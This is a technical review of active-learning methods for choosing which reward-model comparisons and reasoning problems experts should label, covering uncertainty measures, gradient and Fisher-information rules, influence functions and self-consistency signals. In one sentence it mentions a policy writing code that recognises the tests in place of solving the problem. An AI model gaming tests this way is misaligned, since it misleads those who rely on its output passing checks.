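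This error is a serious problem for anyone who needs the variance's actual value, but less serious for selection, which needs only a ranking. In Young's linear example, the error multiplies every item's variance by the same factor, so the most uncertain items still rank highest, but this isn't guaranteed in larger networks.

Heiss and colleagues list other training choices that change how much the models disagree, including the learning rate, the batch size and whether each model trains on its own random sample of the data. Developers usually set these for accuracy and accept whatever disagreement results. *JUCAL* corrects for this with two numbers fitted on held-out labels, one that adjusts each model's confidence and one that adjusts the spread between models. On text classification, it reduced prediction loss by up to 15% compared with existing corrections, but this doesn't show that it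 would improve the choice of which outputs to label.

### Less uncertainty and better performance

BALD selects data whose labels are expected to reveal the most about a model's parameters, but some parameters have little effect on the predictions that matter. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that mutual information, which BALD uses as its score, can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. The paper describes it as an approximate measure of how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Mutual information can still help to choose data, but it isn't the best guide if the goal is better predictions.

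Lower uncertainty doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* points out that more data can make an overconfident model less certain and more accurate, while another model may grow more confident as its predictions become less accurate.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that the best measure depends on the *task loss*, the penalty used to judge the model's performance. Mutual information corresponds to log loss, which penalises every error in a predicted probability. If only the choice of label matters, the task loss is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The corresponding measure of ignorance is zero whenever all the models give the same label the highest probability, however much those probabilities differ.

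The two measures can rank outputs in opposite orders. Suppose half the models give one output a 0.55 chance of acceptance and half give it 0.95. The mutual information is 0.17 bits, but the zero-one measure is 0 because every model gives acceptance a probability above 0.5. If half the models give a second output a 0.4 chance and half give it 0.6, the mutual information is 0.03 bits, while the zero-one measure is 0.1.

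In Hofman and colleagues' tests on images of digits, clothing and medical samples, using the zero-one measure to choose which examples to label gave the highest accuracy for a given number of labels. Mutual information was better at recognising images unlike the training data. They also proved that the best ranking for deciding which predictions to withhold uses total uncertainty, without separating ignorance from ambiguity. An organisation that wants to catch bad outputs could therefore reasonably rank them by total uncertainty, even if it uses another measure to choose which training examples to label.

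These results don't show which measure suits a reward model. The zero-one measure is about which output wins each pair, but the policy is trained on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Two reward models could therefore pick the same winner in every pair and still lead to quite different policies.

*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) reports the worst result for BALD. Inoshita and Ueno used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, each of which three to five people had labelled with emotions such as joy or anger. A linear layer predicted the emotion from a frozen language model's embeddings. Each selection rule chose 500 comments in each of 20 rounds, and Inoshita and Ueno repeated the procedure three times.

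| Selection rule | Final accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.461, 0.457, 0.457 |
| Random selection | 0.456, 0.453, 0.454 |
| BALD | 0.297, 0.084, 0.201 |

Inoshita and Ueno think BALD filled its batches with rare emotions because nothing in the rule keeps a batch varied. That is plausible with batches of 500, but they did not test a version that enforces variety, so selection by ignorance might still work on subjective tasks. In their test, though, BALD did far worse than random selection, while plain entropy, which BALD was meant to improve on, did slightly better than random.

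The same model's uncertainty estimates were useful for finding mistakes. Given one wrong and one correct prediction, total entropy was higher for the wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 64% for mutual information. With an ordinary ensemble of five linear layers, the figures were 68% and 53%, so mutual information, which measures disagreement among the layers, was barely better than chance. Mutual information is not designed to find the mistakes that ambiguity causes, but the gap supports using total entropy to catch errors.

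### Disputed labels and unclear guidelines

Ambiguous outputs are more useful to review when the instructions to reviewers can change. Suppose a guideline for medical answers requires them to "recommend professional care", and one answer suggests that the reader "might consider talking to someone". If physicians split evenly on whether this is enough, another vote would teach the model almost nothing, but clarifying the guideline would settle this case and every similar one.

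The physicians in the study by Hisada and colleagues disagreed on about 220 items. If twenty of those disagreements came from one vague criterion, a single decision about that criterion could resolve all twenty. BALD tends not to select such cases for the people who write the guidelines, because the models in a well-trained ensemble will all predict that either verdict is plausible. A disputed output can therefore be well worth an expert's time even if it is a poor training example.

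Some disagreements about labels do not need a ruling. A rule declaring a joke funny, for example, would make the labels consistent but hide a real difference between readers. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, distinguish mistakes from plausible differences in judgement, and note that both can occur on the same item. They also warn of circular reasoning, in which people conclude that a task is subjective because the labels vary, then explain the variation by saying the task is subjective.

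Asking reviewers to explain their labels helps tell these cases apart. Gruber and colleagues describe a procedure by Weber-Genzel and colleagues in which annotators explain their labels, then judge in a second round whether each explanation is valid. If a reviewer withdraws a label after reading the explanations, the label was probably a mistake. If both sides stand by their reasons and cite the same sentence of the guidelines, that sentence probably needs rewriting. Explanations are also useful when reviewers agree, since they may have chosen the same label for different reasons.

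### Separating the two in practice

The most direct test for genuine ambiguity is to have several experts label the same output independently. Two labels are rarely enough. If experts are evenly split on an output, two of them will agree half the time, compared with 82% of the time if they are split 90 to 10. With five reviewers, all five agree 6% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second, but a budget of 200 labels then covers only 40 outputs.

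Organisations can reduce the cost by collecting extra labels for only some items. GoEmotions added annotators when the first three disagreed, as they did on 28.5% of the comments in one part of the data. If each dispute needs two extra labels, the average is about 3.6 labels per item instead of five. This method misses ambiguous items on which the first three agree by chance, as happens a quarter of the time when reviewers are evenly split between two labels.

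The repeated labels can also train a second model to predict how much people will disagree. Gruber and colleagues describe a rule by Baumler and colleagues that selects items where the predicted disagreement differs most from the main model's entropy. The rule would skip the joke, where both are high, and select the drug question if physicians usually agree on such questions. It can also find outputs that people would dispute even though the main model's entropy is low, which BALD cannot do.

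*Soft labels* keep the experts' disagreement in the training data. If three of five experts prefer answer 1, the soft label is 0.6, whereas a majority label records only that answer 1 won. In a Bradley–Terry model, the soft label fits best when the two rewards differ by 0.41. The majority label always fits better with a larger difference, so it pushes the model towards certainty even though the experts were nearly evenly split. Training on all five votes separately has the same effect as training on the soft label, so the disagreement is lost only if someone reduces the votes to a majority first.

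The evidence for soft labels is mixed. Inoshita and Ueno measured how far predictions were from the annotators' actual votes, with 0 being a perfect match. Their main method scored almost the same with soft labels (0.490) as with majority labels (0.492). The simpler methods did slightly worse with soft labels until their confidence was later adjusted. Soft labels are also rough estimates here, because each comment had only three to five votes.

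Reviewers can also report their own uncertainty. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that accepts answers such as "I don't know" or "cat or dog", and keeps them distinct from a confident statement that the chances are even. If one reviewer answers "cat" and another "cat or dog", the method gives half the weight to "cat" and leaves the other half undecided between the two. To make a prediction, it splits the undecided half equally, which gives a 75% chance of a cat.

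In some of their experiments, selection rules that used these answers beat ordinary uncertainty sampling. One rule favours items where the model's answer is imprecise, which can happen because few similar items have been labelled or because reviewers of similar items didn't know either. In the second case, the rule may keep sending similar items to people who can't judge them.

A single "undecidable" button would mix several problems. A physician who lacks the right specialty should pass the output to a colleague, and one who finds the guidelines unclear should send it to whoever maintains them. If two answers are equally good, a tie is a usable label.

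## Expected model change and the choice of comparisons

BALD uses the spread of an ensemble's predictions to estimate how much a label would reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Other rules need only one trained model. They estimate how much a label would change the model's parameters or improve chosen predictions, and send experts the items with the largest expected effect. For a reward model, the items are pairs of answers, and researchers disagree about whether it is most useful to label pairs that are nearly tied, moderately different or far apart.

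### Expected gradient length

A neural network learns in small steps. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss (the penalty that training reduces) changes with each parameter, and each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A long gradient means a large step. Nobody knows the label before the expert gives it, so the rule calculates the gradient for every possible label and averages the lengths, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

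expected gradient length = Σ p(y) × ‖gradient if the label is y‖

Settles, Craven and Ray introduced expected gradient length in *Multiple-Instance Active Learning* (2007). Their training labels showed which images contained a certain object but not where it was, and a person then labelled individual regions. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After 100 region labels, this chance had risen by 0.095 with expected gradient length, 0.092 with uncertainty sampling and 0.068 with random selection. In a similar test on newsgroup posts, the gains were 0.055, 0.055 and 0.008. Expected gradient length clearly beat random selection but was hardly better than uncertainty sampling, which is simpler.

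Each item needs one gradient for each possible label, which takes a lot of compute if the gradient covers billions of parameters and little if it covers only the last layer. *Active Discriminative Text Representation Learning* (2016) gives another reason not to add up the changes in every layer. The lower layers extract features and the top layer uses them, so changes in the two aren't comparable.

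The gradient also describes only the initial change in the model. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System* (2026), a study of models that predict how buildings heat and cool, warns that the estimate may be unreliable where the network is highly nonlinear.

*Active Learning for Speech Recognition* (2016) derives the rule from the goal of reducing the variance of the model's estimates. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows that the version that squares the gradient lengths is approximately an upper bound on expected information gain. So if the expected length is small, the label can't give the model much information, but a large expected length doesn't guarantee that it will.

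### The linear case

The calculation is exact for a Bradley–Terry reward model with one linear layer. Let w be the layer's weights and d the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. The predicted probability that the expert prefers answer 1 is p = σ(w·d).

If the expert picks answer 1, the loss is −log p and its gradient is −(1 − p)d. If the expert picks answer 2, the loss is −log(1 − p) and the gradient is pd. The first outcome has probability p and the second 1 − p, so

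expected gradient length = p(1 − p)‖d‖ + (1 − p)p‖d‖ = 2p(1 − p)‖d‖

A tie with p = 0.5 and a difference of length 1 scores 0.5, while a pair with p = 0.9 and a difference of length 4 scores 0.72. A comparison with a fairly certain outcome can therefore change the model more than a tie if its two answers differ more.

The two outcomes contribute equally to the score. For the pair at 0.9, there is a 90% chance of a step of length 0.4 and a 10% chance of one of length 3.6, and each contributes 0.36. If answer 1 is better and experts pick answer 2 only by mistake, one time in ten, then half of the expected change comes from wrong labels, which the formula does not distinguish from informative ones.

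Outliers cause a similar problem. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) notes that rules of this kind tend to choose items with large feature values. A garbled answer might have an embedding so far from all the others that the difference d has length 10. Even at p = 0.95, that pair scores 0.95, more than either pair above. Dividing the score by the length of d would remove this bias but leave only 2p(1 − p), which ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does.

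Confident errors score low because the rule relies on the model's own probabilities. For a linear model that predicts whether an expert will accept a single output, the formula is the same with the output's embedding in place of d. The faulty code in the invented pool (D) has a predicted probability of 0.98, so its score is 0.039 times the length of its embedding. If all six embeddings are equally long, D ranks last. But if an expert rejected D, the step would be 25 times the expected one, and the largest that any of the six could produce, based on the average of the four models.

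### Fisher information and D-optimal design

*Fisher information* measures how precisely a set of labels would determine the parameters. In the linear Bradley–Terry model, each comparison contributes the matrix

p(1 − p) d dᵀ

and the contributions add up. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the expert's choice, and d dᵀ records which features the comparison tests. The inverse of the total approximates the spread of errors in the estimated weights. The sum of a contribution's diagonal entries is p(1 − p)‖d‖², which is 0.25 for the tie above and 1.44 for the pair at 0.9. Squaring the length increases the advantage of pairs that differ in many ways.

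With only one feature, a tie provides no information, because two answers with equal rewards must have the same feature value, so their feature difference d is zero. A comparison whose outcome is certain provides almost none. The Fisher information is greatest at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the model gives the better answer a 92% chance of winning. Expected gradient length peaks at a difference of about 1.5, where that chance is 82%. With thousands of features, two answers can have equal rewards and still differ in many ways, so some near ties are very informative.

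The total is a matrix, but ranking batches requires a single number. *D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics, chooses the batch that maximises the determinant of the matrix, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. Suppose the matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, so its determinant is 400. A tied pair that differs by one unit in the first feature raises the determinant to 401, and one that differs by one unit in the second raises it to 425. The method therefore favours pairs that differ in the features about which past labels provide the least information.

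Using the determinant also discourages choosing near-copies, whereas expected gradient length scores each copy separately and equally. If both diagonal entries start at 1, the first tied pair that tests a feature raises the determinant by 25%, an identical second pair raises it by 20%, and an identical tenth pair raises it by 8%.

As with the Laplace approximation, the size of the matrix limits the method to a small part of a large model. Liu and colleagues, in their statistical survey of human feedback, list 4,096 features for a language model with 7 billion parameters. For a linear layer on those features, the matrix has about 17 million entries. They also say that the method often relies on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks.

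### Influence on chosen predictions

Like BALD, expected gradient length and D-optimal design can favour labels that do little for the predictions that matter. *Influence functions* estimate the effect of a training item on the loss for a chosen set of test items. For a new item z and a reference set R,

influence = −g_Rᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the gradient for the new item, g_R is the gradient for the reference set, and H measures the curvature of the training loss. A negative value means that training on the item should reduce the reference loss. In the linear Bradley–Terry model, H is the Fisher information of the labelled pairs, up to scaling.

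Suppose H is diagonal and the reference loss depends only on the first weight, with g_R = (1, 0). A label with gradient (0.5, 0) reduces the reference loss, while a label with gradient (0, 3) has no influence on it, even though its gradient is six times as long.

*Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation* (2024) points out that the influence formula needs the new item's label, which an item in the pool does not have. Averaging over the possible labels, as expected gradient length does, would give every pair an expected influence of zero. The influence formula uses the gradient's direction as well as its length, so the probability-weighted gradients for the two labels cancel: p × −(1 − p)d + (1 − p) × pd = 0.

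Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Selection for Active Learning*, instead treat the model's most likely label as correct. They calculate g_Rᵀ H⁻¹ once, using an approximation that avoids inverting H, and then need only one gradient and one multiplication for each image in the pool. They report that the method needed at least 12% fewer labels than the best alternative on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 16% fewer on COCO, an object detection dataset. But in the image classification tests they used the test set as the reference set, so the method selected images using the same labels that were later used to evaluate it. The CIFAR-10 figure therefore probably overstates the method's advantage. Treating the most likely label as correct also gives a confident error a very small gradient, and so usually little influence.

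Influence functions are less reliable in deep networks. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings and attributed earlier successes to the particular cases studied. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there, but neural networks usually violate both assumptions.

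*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence estimates by training language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. It then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences as the source of what the full model had learned. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

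Inverting the full curvature matrix of such a model is impractical, so Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations. The one that needs the least computation ignores curvature and measures only how similar two gradients are. The other two estimate curvature from an extra pass over the training data. All three scale every gradient to the same length, because otherwise a few outliers would dominate the ranking. The effect of removing one example also varies considerably from one training run to the next, which would be a problem even if the calculation were exact.

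These objections matter much less for a linear layer on a frozen language model. With a small penalty on large weights, its loss has a single minimum, which training can reach. But the estimate then describes only this last layer and misses any information that the layer's input features leave out.

### Three pairs, three rules

Three invented pairs, with embedding differences of length 1, 4 and 6, show how the recent proposals for reward models differ. The margin of error is half the width of the likely range for the reward difference.

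| Pair | Predicted preference | Reward difference | Margin of error | Fisher information | Margin minus difference | Difference plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moderate difference | 0.90 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.44 | −0.2 | 4.2 |
| Large gap | 0.993 | 5 | 3 | 0.24 | −2 | 8 |

In the last three columns, Fisher information selects the pair with a moderate difference, the margin minus the difference selects the near tie, and their sum selects the pair with a large gap.

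**Moderate differences.** *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Active Reward Modeling*, applied D-optimal design to reward models. It compares pairs with a nearly certain winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The reward model was a small network that took a language model's embeddings as input. The paper applied the method to the network's last layer, which had 64 features, so the matrix had only 4,096 entries.

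There are still too many possible batches to compare them all, so they started with every candidate pair included, calculated how much each one contributed to the determinant, and kept the pairs that contributed most. Because this method scores pairs one at a time, it protects less against choosing near-copies, though a large group of copies in the pool does lower the score of each.

They drew prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collections and generated answers with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they sampled 500 prompts with ten answers each, drew 20,000 candidate pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 for labelling. An existing reward model labelled the selected pairs. The rival selection rules included entropy, the largest predicted reward difference, a batch version of BALD, and maximising the spread of d regardless of p.

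The new reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and the labelling model was used to score the ranking and the top choice. Over five runs, D-optimal design did better than the alternatives on both measures, and its results varied less between runs. A version that also counted the information from earlier batches did similarly well. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved both measures.

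All the rules did better when a pair could contain answers to different prompts, and the entropy rule improved most. Such comparisons also help put the rewards for different prompts on one scale. But a reward model can compare a recipe with tax advice far more easily than an expert can, so the gain might be smaller with human labels.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on informative embeddings. If the features barely distinguish code that solves a problem from code that recognises the tests, d is close to zero, and so are the pair's Fisher information and expected gradient length. The rule would then skip the comparison that might train the model to distinguish them.

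**Near ties.** *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims instead to predict the winner of every pair correctly. If the likely range for a reward difference lies entirely above zero, the winner is already known and the range's width doesn't matter. The paper's greedy rule therefore picks the pair for which the margin of error minus the absolute reward difference is largest. This rule doesn't always choose the closest tie. A pair with a difference of 0.5 and a margin of 1.5 scores 1, twice the score of the near tie in the table.

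A theoretical example shows how many labels this can save. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, so a label on one gives no information about the others. The true reward difference is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest range keeps labelling all 100, and needs on the order of 10,000 labels to determine every winner. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs once it has determined their winners, and needs on the order of 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

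However, about half of those 200 labels go to the last pair, where a reward difference of 0.1 means that experts prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time. Misranking this pair lowers a reward model's accuracy as much as misranking an obvious pair, but it would do very little harm to a policy trained on that model.

The main experiment trained a linear layer on a frozen language model, using recorded human choices from the Anthropic data. The baselines were random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design, a rule that picks the widest range, and one that takes the first sufficiently doubtful pair in a shuffled list. The greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than all five baselines, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling nearly caught up after a slow start.

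The trained reward models also chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The greedy rule beat every baseline on average, though its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method. It used most of its labels on the hard pairs, which all tested the same direction in the embedding. The paper argues for choosing near ties, but it found that choosing them by p alone can work badly.

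*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) builds on the hypothesis that a policy learns more from the difference in quality between two answers than from how good either one is (Geng and colleagues, 2025). Thirty language models answer each prompt, and an ensemble estimates each answer's reward and how uncertain that estimate is. A selection rule picks two answers, a language-model judge labels the pair, and the ensemble retrains after each batch.

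DeltaUCB picks the pair of answers with the largest best-case gap, which is the upper limit for one answer's reward minus the lower limit for the other's. Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 ± 1, B has 1 ± 0.5 and C has 2 ± 3. The best-case gap is 3.5 for A over B and 5 for A over C, so the rule pairs A with C, even though the model expects B to be worse than C. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws plausible rewards at random, then picks the answer with the highest reward in one draw and the answer with the lowest in another. Both rules therefore still favour uncertain answers to some extent.

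Melikidze and colleagues used each method to build a dataset from about 60,000 prompts. They trained a new reward model on each dataset and, separately, a policy. For the policy they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the four policy tests and 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

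| Method | How it picks two answers | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two answers likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMin | Judge scores all 30, takes best and worst | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One large and one small model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | Likely best and likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
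| DeltaUCB | Largest best-case gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison produced a worse policy than random selection did, but a reward model of about the same quality. The large-gap rules improved both. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000.

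More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection on the policy tests came from AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers. The lead on mathematics and instruction following was much smaller. When two other training methods replaced DPO, random selection did very well on large datasets, although the large-gap rules were still among the best and needed fewer pairs.

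### Whether the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from different goals. The greedy rule is meant to predict winners, and those predictions are least certain for near ties. A policy trained by DPO needs clear examples of what to do and what to avoid, and two excellent answers provide little contrast. Melikidze and colleagues found that DTS often chose such pairs.

The rules also select different things. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, each prompt comes with two fixed answers, and the rule selects which prompts to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* labels every prompt once, using its rule to select which two of 30 answers to compare. An organisation could combine them, using gaps to pair the answers and doubt to choose the prompts, but neither paper tests this.

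The difference in goals doesn't fully explain these results, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in its own study, while Shen and colleagues found that choosing the largest predicted difference trained reward models less well than D-optimal design. One possible reason is that their version ignored uncertainty, so it kept choosing pairs whose outcome the model could already predict. Another possible reason is the pool, since thirty models of very different sizes give answers that differ in many ways, and a long d can make up for a fairly predictable winner. No one has compared the three approaches on the same data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* did not test D-optimal design or the greedy rule, and the study of the greedy rule did not test a large-gap rule.

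The DeltaQwen result may matter most for an organisation with few expert hours. DeltaQwen produced the best policy in the table without any labels, by assuming that a model with 32 billion parameters gives better answers than one with 0.6 billion. Pairs with large gaps seem to be good training data mainly because of the contrast between the answers, so a judge could label most of them and leave the doubtful comparisons to the experts. An expert's label on a large-gap pair is valuable mainly when it contradicts the prediction, and none of these rules can identify those pairs in advance.

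## The policy's own confidence and the consistency of its answers

The rules described so far depend on models trained to predict an expert's label. Developers can also get clues about whether an answer is right from the policy that wrote it, without expert labels. They can check the probability the policy gave its answer, ask it to rate its own confidence, or run the same prompt several times and see whether the answers agree.

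### Signals from the policy

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then look improbable simply because they are long. *Perplexity* corrects for length:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t. Perplexity is 1.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and 3.33 if every token has a probability of 0.3. High perplexity means low confidence in that exact wording, so a correct answer phrased unusually can look doubtful.

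*Stated confidence* is the number a policy outputs when prompted for the probability that its answer is correct. It is available even when a company does not reveal token probabilities. A related method, *P(True)*, prompts the policy to judge whether an answer is correct and measures the probability of the token "true".

The *entropy* of the output distribution measures how widely the policy's probability spreads over possible answers. Developers can't list every possible answer, so they estimate entropy by sampling a few and averaging −log p(answer). Wording affects this measure too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These count as three different answers, so entropy can be high even when every answer names the same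 city.

The solution is to group answers by meaning before counting them. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly use a second language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups two answers if each entails the other. "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but not the reverse, so this test would put them in separate groups.

*Sample agreement* is the share of samples with the same meaning as the answer under review, and *semantic entropy* is the entropy across groups of samples that share a meaning. Suppose nine of ten samples say "Paris" in three different wordings, which appear four, three and two times, and the tenth says "Rome". The entropy is 1.85 bits if each wording counts as a separate answer. If the samples are grouped by meaning, nine agree and the entropy is 0.47 bits.

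In the invented pool, a rule that favours low agreement picks the joke (B), where four of ten samples agree, and then the drug question (C), where six do. The faulty code (D) ties for last place because all ten samples agree. B's low score is weak evidence about its quality, since a request for a joke has many good answers. Agreement is a better guide when a question has one right answer, because if only six of ten samples agree, at least four must be wrong. Even then, all ten samples could agree on a wrong answer.

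### Active Preference Learning

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used the policy's entropy to help choose which pairs of answers to label. They trained with DPO, in which the policy's own probabilities imply a reward for each answer:

implied reward = β log(probability now / probability before training)

They set β to 0.2. If training has made one answer 1,000 times more probable and another 1,000 times less probable, the implied rewards are 1.38 and −1.38. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy then gives the first answer a 94% chance of being preferred to the second. Factors this large are common for long texts, because raising the probability of each of 50 tokens by 15% multiplies the probability of the whole text by about 1,000.

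In the version that uses both signals, each round of the summarising task works like this:

1. The system draws 8,192 Reddit posts at random.
2. It estimates the policy's entropy for each post from eight samples and keeps the 2,048 posts with the highest entropy.
3. The current policy writes two summaries of each remaining post.
4. The system calculates the implied rewards and keeps the 128 pairs with the largest difference, or *margin*.
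5. GPT-4, standing in for a human expert, picks the better summary in each pair.
6. The policy returns to its original parameters and trains on all the pairs labelled so far.

So the method first selects posts where the policy is unsure what to write, and then selects pairs where the policy is sure which summary is better, to find confident errors. As with a Bradley–Terry reward model, a surprising label has more effect on training. DPO gives the pair above a weight of 0.06 if the label confirms the policy's prediction and 0.94 if it contradicts it.

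This argument is weaker than it looks. A near tie has a weight of about 0.5 whichever answer wins, so by weight alone, the large-margin pair is better only if the policy picks the wrong winner more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident errors among the selected pairs, but a rule that selects confident predictions will find many such errors even if most of the predictions are right. Part of the gain may come from the contrast between the two answers, which also helped in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues.

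The other task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The table gives the trained policy's win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. The policy was compared with the original model on reviews and with human-written summaries on Reddit posts. Each figure is the average of nine runs.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
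| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Entropy alone did about as well as random selection, and adding it to the margin rule did not consistently help. Muldrew and colleagues recommend the margin rule by itself because it is simpler. Both policies tested had fewer than a billion parameters, and a 2026 trial with modern models had less encouraging results.

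### Buying answers for reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the policy attempts each problem several times, and a program rewards the attempts that match a reference answer. Someone has to supply the reference answers. One way to avoid this work is to treat the policy's most common answer to each problem as correct.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a policy on its own majority answers worked briefly and then failed badly. When the most common answer was wrong, training made it more common, so the policy's majority answers became less accurate and the next round of training was worse. Performance remained stable when the researchers left out the problems with wrong majorities.

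They therefore proposed obtaining reference answers for a few problems and using majority answers for some of the rest. They measured the value of a reference answer by how much it would change the *advantages*, the numbers that determine which attempts training encourages. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. The *corrective advantage gap* is the distance between the advantages calculated from the reference answer and those calculated from the majority answer.

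Suppose that five of eight attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, and the correct answer is 15. Grading against the majority answer gives each 12 an advantage of 0.77 and every other attempt −1.29. Grading against the reference answer gives each 15 an advantage of 1.73 and every other attempt −0.58. The gap between the two sets of advantages is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight attempts. The gap would be 2.8 if the correct answer were 20, which none of the attempts gave, and zero if it were 12. A reference answer is therefore most valuable when the policy sometimes finds the right answer but usually gives a particular wrong one.

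Calculating the gap requires the reference answer, so CARE uses two small classifiers instead. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right from the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its attempts and the distribution of its answers. CARE trains on the majority answer for the problems where that answer looks most likely to be right. The second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE requests reference answers for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest.

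The budget covered reference answers for 20% of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition and other mathematics problems for Qwen3 models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

| Problems with reference answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Highest entropy across answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
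| Lowest token probability | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| Largest true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing problems by the policy's entropy or token probability gave results close to random selection. CARE gained 2.8 to 8.1 percentage points over random selection, but much of this probably came from dropping unreliable problems. The other methods that sent 20% of problems to experts trained on majority answers for the rest, and they improved when Wang and colleagues removed the unreliable ones. Comparing selection by the true gap with random selection is fairer, because both treat the remaining problems the same way. Selection by the true gap gained 2.8 points for the 4B model and 4.1 for the 8B model, but nothing for the smallest. On logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 6.4% with random selection, 4.1% with entropy and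 21.0% with CARE.

Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, instead favour problems where the policy's confidence matches its results. For each problem, they sample 64 attempts and correlate perplexity with correctness:

r = ((U₁ − U₀) / s) × √(K₀K₁ / K²)

U₁ and U₀ are the average perplexities of the correct and wrong attempts, s is the standard deviation of all perplexities, and K₁ and K₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong attempts out of K. If half the attempts are correct, U₁ is 1.2, U₀ is 1.6 and s is 0.4, then r is −0.5. The method picks the problems with the lowest r, where confident attempts tend to be correct.

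The reasoning is almost the opposite of that behind expected gradient length, which favors examples whose labels would change the model most. Yi and colleagues found that correct attempts with low token probabilities produced very large updates and made training unstable. They tested the rule by using it to select 30% of the training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, selecting the full 30% before training gave 72.1% accuracy, against 70.8% for random selection, 71.0% for high perplexity and 70.3% for high entropy. Training on every problem gave 73.2%.

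A variant that chose problems from each batch during training reached 72.9%. Choosing by perplexity or entropy in the same way reached 72.1% and 71.8%, compared with 68.2% for random selection. Random selection scored higher when all the problems were chosen in advance, so its weak result here accounts for part of the other methods' lead.

The paper presents the method as a way to reduce annotation costs, but both versions of the score depend on which attempts are correct. The reference answers must therefore exist before selection begins, so the method saves training computation instead. Perplexity and entropy can be computed without reference answers, so they could be used to choose which answers to buy.

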